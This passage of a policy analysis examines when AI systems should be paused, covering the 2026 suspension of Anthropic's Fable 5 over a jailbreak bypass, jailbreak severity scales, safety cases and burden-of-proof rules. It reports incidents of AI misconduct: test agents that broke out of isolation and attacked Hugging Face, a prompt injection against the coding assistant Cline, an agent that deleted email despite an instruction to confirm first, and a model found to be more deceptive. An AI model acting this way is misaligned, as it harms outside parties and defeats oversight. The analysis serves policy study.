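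Moussouris is a long-standing critic of broad export controls, and Anthropic chose to show her the paper, so her support is not fully independent. But she had relevant expertise and had seen the evidence, unlike some of the people who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 100. Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. So while their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, it is weak evidence about how serious the bypass was.

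Anthropic's broadest objection was that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The technical part of this claim is sound. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, describes jailbreaks as a fundamental vulnerability of machine learning and notes that in April the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If a single narrow bypass is enough to withdraw a model, no current frontier model should be on the market.

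However, this doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Someone who wants to pause all frontier releases could accept Anthropic's reasoning and conclude that they should all stop. Anthropic needed its evidence about weaker models to explain why a narrow bypass was tolerable.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter to Anthropic. According to Freifeld (2026), who saw a copy for Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

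A restriction on foreigners is a strange response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique. It makes more sense if officials were already worried about foreign access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the directive without being the main reason for it.

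Officials also responded to the charge that they were applying an impossible standard. One told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, so the administration did not consider them national security threats. On this view, a bypass that would be acceptable in a weaker model is unacceptable in Fable 5, because the next bypass might unlock much more dangerous abilities.

This is a reasonable argument, and CNAS partly supports it. Anthropic itself had reported that UK AISI found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to tasks in which the model works as an agent. A jailbreak that isn't universal can still unblock one very dangerous ability, so Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one is only partly reassuring. But the government had acted on evidence of a bypass that apparently unblocked no special abilities. To show that Fable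 5 was dangerous, the government needed evidence that somebody could reach the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Other complaints concerned Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials claim that Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Anthropic's side disputes this. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, and another told Freifeld that the government had approved it. A developer's attitude affects how quickly it would deal with a serious flaw, but doesn't show that this flaw was serious.

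Members of Congress couldn't tell whether the government had better evidence. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* quotes Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who thought the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a matter of national security. Senator Angus King, an independent, was more sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic, with which it had fallen out earlier in the year over the military use of the company's models.

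On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for ending the restriction. They also asked whether the worrying capability was already available in other models, including open-weight models that anyone can download. If it was widely available, restricting one company would do little to keep it from attackers.

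The government responded publicly in July, after the suspension had ended. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government may have had a stronger case in private, but the public evidence establishes little more than a working bypass.

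### What it took to lift the suspension

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

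In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. This figure covers one known technique. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also did well against known attacks before they failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new bypass.

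Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If programmers made ten million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every hundred, that would add 100,000 false alarms a day. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and she argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it did.

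The safety benefit is harder to see. When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that this model, among others, could identify the same flaws, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment would lose very little. The classifier could still be useful if it also blocked similar requests on which Fable 5 would do much better than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the original safeguards were already good, which makes the suspension harder to justify. The suspension ended after 18 days with a slightly stricter filter and closer cooperation with the government, but no public evidence that a serious danger had been removed.

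### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Anthropic's argument about weaker models depends on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose criminals with existing tools break into 1,000 businesses a year, and a new model would raise that to 1,050. Its marginal risk is 50 break-ins a year. If defenders could also use it to prevent 80 break-ins a year, releasing it would leave businesses safer overall.

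Existing tools are the baseline for judging how much danger a model adds, and they change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw when no other tool could would have given attackers an enormous advantage, but the same ability gives them nothing today because every scanner detects it.

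A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the number of break-ins by 5 per cent over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. But after ten releases, the number has risen from 1,000 to about 1,630 (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The choice of baseline therefore depends on what a government proposes to stop. If it withdraws one model, the fair comparison is with the models that remain on sale. A pause on a whole category would stop those models too, so it should be compared with a world in which nobody could use any of them. GPT-5.5's ability to reproduce Amazon's results was a strong objection to singling out Fable 5, but would be a weak objection to a pause that also covered GPT-5.5. Jassy's worry about every developer's models raises the question of such a pause.

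A wider pause still couldn't remove every model from the baseline. Criminals would keep any open-weight models they had already downloaded, and foreign developers might ignore the pause. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Mythos within months. If she is right, the marginal risk of releasing Fable 5 will fall quickly while the total risk from such models rises.

### Scoring a bypass

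After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published in July uses four criteria:

- capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack;
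- discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however easy the technique is to find or use. Assessors can't lower the provisional level, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no way to fix the problem soon.

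The table applies these criteria to Amazon's bypass and to AI Now's Friendly Fire attack on coding agents. The scores are the author's own rough judgements, given in words because the public evidence is too limited to support exact numbers.

| Criterion | Fable 5 bypass | Friendly Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: weaker models gave the same results | Medium: the attacker can run a program on the machine of someone who only wanted to have some code checked |
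| Breadth | Low: it identified several flaws but produced only one demonstration of an exploit | Medium: AI Now tested one kind of job, but the attacker's program could do many things |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: the results took several manual steps | Medium: the attack worked unchanged on four models, but its success rate is unknown |
| Discoverability | High: Anthropic publicly described the technique in outline on 12 June | High: AI Now published its findings |

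On these scores, the bypass that led to the recall of Fable 5 is informational, the lowest level on the scale. That rating depends heavily on Anthropic's tests of weaker models. If an independent laboratory found that Fable 5 gave attackers even a small advantage, scoring would continue, but the low scores for breadth and ease would probably still keep the bypass well below critical.

Friendly Fire rates as more serious, although no government suspended anything because of it. It fits the scale badly because Anthropic designed the criteria for jailbreaks. A strict assessor might give Friendly Fire no points for capability gain, since the attacker learns nothing about hacking from the agent. The scale would then rate the attack as merely informational, even though it lets a stranger run a program on someone's computer. For prompt injections, capability gain has to include access to the victim's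 machine, data and accounts.

CNAS proposes four criteria of its own for the US government to use. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) largely overlap with breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's draft. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, which matters because a jailbroken agent can carry out many steps of an attack by itself, while a person who gets one forbidden answer still has to do the rest.

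Who assigns the scores may matter as much as the criteria. A developer has a commercial reason to find that weaker models can do the same thing, and the officials who suspended Fable 5 had a political reason to find that they couldn't. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models. That would have answered the central question about Fable 5. But Anthropic needed about two weeks to review the evidence, so officials would sometimes have to act before the results were ready.

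### Agents that reached real systems

The Fable 5 suspension followed a demonstration in which nobody was hurt. In several other cases in 2026, AI agents or people using AI did reach someone else's systems.

The best-known case came in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

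Perez cites an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted more than 70,000 messages between the agents. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. If so, they attacked it without any wish to damage it.

The episode is strong evidence that frontier agents can cooperate to attack a company nobody told them to attack. Previously, this had mostly been forecast or shown in laboratory experiments. Although 700 agents were involved, the episode counts as one failure rather than 700, because the agents were exchanging messages and presumably had much in common.

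A test of hacking ability is also an unusual setting, because developers ask the agents to break into systems. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced these agents' safeguards. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack an outside company.

An attack on the coding assistant Cline is better evidence about agents that read untrusted data. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that the attack began with a prompt injection in January and ended with a malicious official update. The update installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of computers, with full system access and without the owners' consent. This clearly shows that prompt injection works outside the laboratory. However, the number of installations does not show whether anything was stolen or how much the owners lost.

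An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The harm was limited to one inbox, but the incident shows the risk of safeguards that depend on the agent obeying an instruction to ask first.

Krebs on Security also reports on an apparently low-skilled Russian-speaking attacker who, according to Amazon's cloud division, used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The attacker used well-known techniques and moved on when a target was well defended.

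An expert could probably have broken into any one of those devices without AI, but a person with few skills would have struggled to attack hundreds of them in five weeks. The AI services added speed and scale, and made the attack possible for someone who might otherwise have failed. Anthropic's draft scale may undervalue this kind of help, because it gives its highest capability-gain score only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. Many unskilled people who each become moderately capable can also cause widespread harm.

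Perez collected a much larger set of cases, about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. He had two language models from different laboratories classify them, then analysed the 1,213 he retained. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the technical ability to stop agents, and mostly lacked the legal authority to stop systems that caused economic or informational harm. Incident collections leave out the many times nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often AI systems cause harm. But Perez's results do suggest that once an agent has started to do damage, its users often lack a reliable way to limit the damage.

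### What poor set-ups explain

Some of these incidents depended on avoidable mistakes by the agents' owners. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the test environment had stayed isolated from the internet. Cline had let any user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, start its automated agent by submitting a report, and it did not properly check what the reports contained. The attacker also needed several other vulnerabilities to get the malicious package into an official release. Yue had given an experimental agent the power to delete her mail.

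These mistakes weaken the case for a category-wide pause but don't eliminate it. The owners could have prevented the harm with better isolation or narrower permissions. But the error by Cline's developers became dangerous because their agent could mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. The same careless set-up would have been harmless with a program that only sorted reports by date. When ordinary mistakes regularly turn a shared weakness into an incident, an estimate of the danger has to include those mistakes, because developers will keep making them.

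The Hugging Face case is more troubling because the set-up failed even though experts were running it. OpenAI is one of the world's leading AI developers and was testing for the kind of ability that makes escape a risk. The escape shows that a developer's assurance that its tests are isolated isn't enough. Anyone relying on isolation to make such testing safe needs evidence that it works against agents as capable as those being tested. One escape does not show that isolation is impossible, though, because OpenAI could still repair the environment and repeat the test more safely.

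## How much proof a pause needs

Regulators will rarely have better evidence than they got from the Hugging Face attack, which was one serious failure in an unusual setting that experts can interpret differently. Whether such evidence justifies a pause depends partly on the facts and partly on who has to make the case and how strong that case must be. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about a pause because they assume different rules of proof.

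### The same evidence under different rules

Suppose a regulator reviews everything known about an agent and puts the chance that it is too dangerous to use at 30 per cent. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the agent stays in use whoever has the burden, because the government cannot show that it is too dangerous and the developer can show that it is safe enough. If the standard is 90 per cent, neither side can prove its case, so the agent stays in use if the burden is on the government and is paused if the burden is on the developer.

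| Who must prove what | Standard | 30% chance of danger | 60% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | More than 50% | Keep using | Pause |
| Developer must prove safety | More than 50% | Keep using | Pause |
| Government must prove danger | At least 90% | Keep using | Keep using |
| Developer must prove safety | At least 90% | Pause | Pause |

If the standard of proof is 50 per cent, who bears the burden matters only in an exact tie. If the standard is 90 per cent, who bears it determines the outcome of nearly every case in which the chance of danger is between 10 and 90 per cent, and most serious disputes about AI probably fall in that range.

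The burden of proof also determines who loses when evidence is missing, and developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. A developer that wins by default has little reason to look for problems or record them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in documents an opposing lawyer could obtain. Moving the burden to developers gives them a reason to investigate, but also a reason to choose tests they expect to pass.

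### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, comes from environmental policy. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it forbids states to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. It doesn't shift the burden of proof or specify how much evidence short of certainty is enough, so a government could accept it and never pause anything.

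The European Commission's communication of 2000 is more specific. It allows officials to act on incomplete science if a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures must be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks, and they must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. They must also review the measures as the science develops. They can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, and can put the burden of proof on the producer in particular cases, but not as a general rule. An AI pause that followed this advice would include a review process and a named party responsible for finding out whether the pause was still necessary.

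Strong forms of the principle do make the reversal general. Anyone who wants to carry out an activity that might cause serious harm must first prove it safe, however speculative the danger. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. A halt on AI might delay a medicine or leave defenders without a tool for finding software flaws, and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. But he accepts a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

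The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that Sunstein's objection defeats only a careless version of the principle. In Steel's account, anyone invoking the principle must specify how serious the harm and how well supported the threat must be, and what precaution they propose. They must then apply the same conditions to the precaution. If it threatens an equally serious harm with equally good support, the principle can't justify it. Otherwise, the principle doesn't lead to paralysis, and they should choose the least burdensome adequate precaution.

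Preventing email agents from sending messages on their own easily passes Steel's test. It takes up people's time, but nobody has a well-supported account of how it would cause serious harm. A pause on frontier training is a harder case. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough evidence against training, then Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state would build the technology first is arguably enough evidence against pausing. Advocates of a pause can respond by requiring stronger evidence than plausibility and showing that only the danger from training meets that standard. They can also redesign the pause to bind rival states, as the treaty proposals do. Steel's version makes the principle coherent, but it doesn't settle whether a country should pause alone.

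### Aircraft of the same design

Regulators of other technologies have had to write down what they must find before acting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues legally binding orders called airworthiness directives. Section 39.5 of its rules, in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), requires the FAA to find, before issuing one, that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type ...". FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* gives the same test.

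"Likely" here refers to the spread of the fault. The FAA doesn't have to show that an accident is likely, or wait for one. A test like this suits a systemic weakness well, and Friendly Fire would provide much of the evidence needed to meet it for one company's coding agent. Every copy of the agent runs the same model, so a weakness found in one copy is likely to be in the rest.

The test would be harder to apply to a whole category. Claude Code and Codex are different designs by different companies, and a regulator using the FAA's test would normally need a finding about each. But eCFR lists engines and appliances as products separate from aircraft. By analogy, a regulator could issue a directive about one language model that applied to every agent built on it. To cover agents built on other models, it would need evidence that those agents have the same unsafe condition, such as the attacks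 that transferred between models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

The test helps much less with frontier models. "Develop" covers a fault that appears with age, such as a crack in a wing, but in an aircraft that already exists. A more capable model that nobody has trained yet is closer to a new design. The escape of OpenAI's agents could justify a directive about the models involved and the isolation around them, but not about every larger future model.

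For a new aircraft design, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules before the FAA certifies it. After certification, the burden shifts to the FAA to find an unsafe condition. The FAA can act on fairly modest evidence of a fault because the manufacturer has already produced a great deal of evidence of safety. An AI rule modeled on section 39.5 alone would lack that earlier requirement to show safety.

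### The Pfizer ruling

In 1998 the European Union withdrew its approval for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, and Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's record of the case (UNEP, 2002).

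*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the limits the court set. Officials do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they can't rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They must first carry out a risk assessment that considers how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The judges gave officials considerable latitude when reviewing their decision, and did not decide whether they themselves would have withdrawn the drug.

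The contest results and the Cline incident are concrete evidence that agents that read untrusted data can be dangerous. A regulator would still have to estimate the losses, and those estimates would probably justify restricting agents with access to payments or passwords long before they justified restricting an assistant that only drafts replies.

A court applying the Pfizer rule would accept the claim that frontier AI agents under test might break out and attack a company, because this has happened. The claim that a superhuman model would escape all human control rests mainly on argument, so the court would want measured evidence for it. Researchers could supply some by testing whether more capable models more often pursue aims nobody gave them or evade monitoring. If both increased with capability, the forecast would no longer be purely hypothetical, even though nobody had observed a model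 escaping all control.

### The AI Act and the gaps around it

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union. As written, the evidence test applies to this milder measure. A recall has no separate threshold, although EU law would still require it to be proportionate. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

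The Commission's power is suited to a dangerous frontier model from one company, and the Commission would have to make its case provider by provider. The power covers models on the market, so it looks poorly suited to harm during training or testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. It is also poorly suited to hijackable agents, because recalling a model would remove harmless summarising tools along with the agents that can make payments. National authorities have separate powers over finished AI systems that present a risk, and they could use those to target the agents instead.

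The Act requires less evidence from organisations that use high-risk systems. Perez notes that they must suspend use when they have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, though this duty has yet to take effect. A power company would need much less evidence to switch off its own agent than the Commission would need to recall the model. That seems right, since the company loses little if it's wrong and can switch the agent back on the next day.

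Most AI rules have no test for when to stop a system. Of 40 laws, treaties, company policies and similar instruments that Perez examined, seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when it may resume. He finds that courts and agencies can act once harm is visible, but are much less able to act on small harms that add up or on catastrophes that happen too fast for anyone to gather evidence. He also warns that a capable agent may corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it. If a regulator waits for high-quality evidence from such a system, the system may be able to prevent the regulator from getting it.

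In 2026 the United States moved towards placing a burden of proof on AI developers without defining what would meet it. An executive order in June set up what it called voluntary testing of frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that this became a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show. Officials who don't know what would satisfy them will keep refusing approval. The Fable 5 directive, issued without a published finding to support it, was an early example. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts review before release as reasonable but wants published thresholds. She points out that export controls on encryption long relied on a publicly known key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

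Florida's attorney general went to court instead, asking for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. The passage quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relies heavily on OpenAI's own admissions that it doesn't fully know how its service works and that the technology could threaten human survival. These admissions make it awkward for OpenAI to call the danger imaginary. They are weaker evidence that ChatGPT in particular is dangerous, because executives can worry about future systems without conceding that the present one is dangerous.

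### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy usually leave the burden of proof on the government and set a high standard for far-reaching measures. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote in 2024 that the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. A general halt on frontier training would be among the most committal AI policies.

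Casper and colleagues, who collect these statements, reply that demanding too much evidence can keep it from ever appearing. Developers choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also prefer to study what is easy to measure. Even a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

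Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco is less convincing. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without reasonably positive evidence, in words that are hard to tell apart from recent statements about AI. Industries do use demands for proof to delay action. But tobacco, acid rain and the ozone hole are on the list of examples because the warnings turned out to be right, and people would have asked for more evidence about false alarms too. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, but they don't make the argument for a high standard of proof any stronger or weaker.

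Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments learn about the risk through registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. They list 15 such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one fully in place, a government institute for studying AI.

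So the paper gives only modest support to a pause, which is a substantive rule, even though it is often read as an argument for acting sooner. Bommasani and a wider group of colleagues have meanwhile moved towards that paper's other conclusion. Their *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) argues that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it, through testing before release, more openness from developers, monitoring of harms, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Both sides now support much the same process rules, but they haven't settled whether dangerous work may continue while the evidence comes in.

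The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The dilemma is milder for hijackable agents, because a competent team can test one in days and a regulator can revise a permission rule soon afterwards. It is severe for frontier models, because developers may release a new generation before anyone has finished studying the previous one.

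A short halt can sometimes ease the dilemma by producing evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller-scale training and tests. Its stated aim, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A pause like this is a substantive restriction but functions as a process rule, so thin evidence is a poor objection to it. Thin evidence is a stronger objection to a long halt on all frontier training. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but some behaviour may appear only in more capable ones, which nobody would be building.

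### Making the developer argue for safety

Engineers in several dangerous industries put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say a safety case aims to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define it more narrowly for advanced AI, as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

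A safety case for the email assistant might start from the claim that a hostile message can't cause serious loss. The developer would support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence: ordinary code prevents the assistant from sending, deleting or paying; testers have tried to get round that code and failed; and the assistant tells users that its summaries are unverified. Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points visible. If the developer also claimed that users will reject a dangerous action when the assistant asks for approval, a reviewer could point out that most of Anthropic's testers did not do so.

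On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and software rewards the results the developer wants. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

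The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor agents live and be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release to customers. A model could therefore pass the review and still be unsafe for programmers to use at work.

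The judges would all work for the developer. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto over a training run. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes make it harder for one enthusiast to push a run through, but everyone who holds one has a stake in the company. OpenAI does not want the government to have a veto. Its proposed federal law, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would require CAISI testing for the most capable models but would not let CAISI "approve or block deployments".

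A company that judges its own models can still decide against releasing one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead without asking permission. Because OpenAI gave something up, the cancellation is better evidence of good faith than a published policy would be. But OpenAI was comparing Astra with an earlier model that had passed, and it already had a recent flagship on sale that month. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what its managers would do if the failing model were their only answer to a competitor.

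### Could anyone meet the burden today?

A safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe, but nobody has agreed what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. He thought engineers should estimate the risks and elected governments should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs, and that their "safety cases" have made the term mean little because there is no agreed threshold to test them against.

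This criticism applies to an existing policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For a model that reaches the policy's highest risk level, it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. The word "acceptably" in a safety case could end up just as vague. Starr's figure doesn't apply directly to the worst frontier risks, because they involve single events with enormous numbers of victims, while a hijacked email agent mostly costs people money. Each kind of risk would need its own threshold.

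Even if a regulator sets a threshold, testing may not be able to show that a system meets it. Suppose no more than one hostile message in 10,000 may hijack an unrestricted email agent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would have to test about 30,000 hostile messages without a single hijack (0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5, among the most resistant models yet tested, failed on single attempts at about 20 times the allowed rate. Passing the test would also show only that the system resists the kinds of attack tested. *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, reports that defences with good test results failed against stronger attacks.

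A developer that removes the agent's dangerous powers doesn't need such a low hijacking rate. The safety case then rests mainly on ordinary code, which engineers know how to check, so a sound one looks achievable now. Putting the burden of proof on developers would therefore stop only part of the category, the agents that both read strangers' text and have valuable powers, until their developers removed one or the other.

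Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument a developer could make that a frontier model is safe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. This argument has worked so far for weaker models, but it gets harder to make with every generation, and a developer that suspects its next model has critical hacking abilities can no longer rely on it.

A developer can also argue that its controls would contain a model that tried to do harm. OpenAI lost confidence in its isolation after the Hugging Face attack, which it now cites as a reason not to depend on sandboxes alone. Since then it has cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. If they keep finding none, that will be real evidence that the controls work, though a model with aims of its own might not report every gap it found.

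The third kind of argument is that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. OpenAI currently rules this out for itself, since its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In the remaining kind, the developer defers to AI advisers that have already proved credible, so it must first show that at least one advanced system is trustworthy.

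A developer today could probably make a respectable case that a modest, heavily isolated frontier run is safe, but could not come close to meeting aviation's standard of proof for the most capable systems. thezvi similarly considers OpenAI's guidelines far better than current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI, even if OpenAI followed all of them. He would also count a prevented escape attempt as an incident, so that the evidence included near misses. A law that demanded aviation-grade proof before frontier training continued would stop that training until the science of AI safety advanced. Some advocates of a pause want that result, but lawmakers should choose it openly rather than cause it unintentionally by requiring proof that a system is "safe".

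A regulator could set a narrower standard that developers might be able to meet. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. Reliable monitoring is easier to test than safety in general, but it omits much of what safety requires, because a developer may see a model misbehave and be unable to stop it in time.

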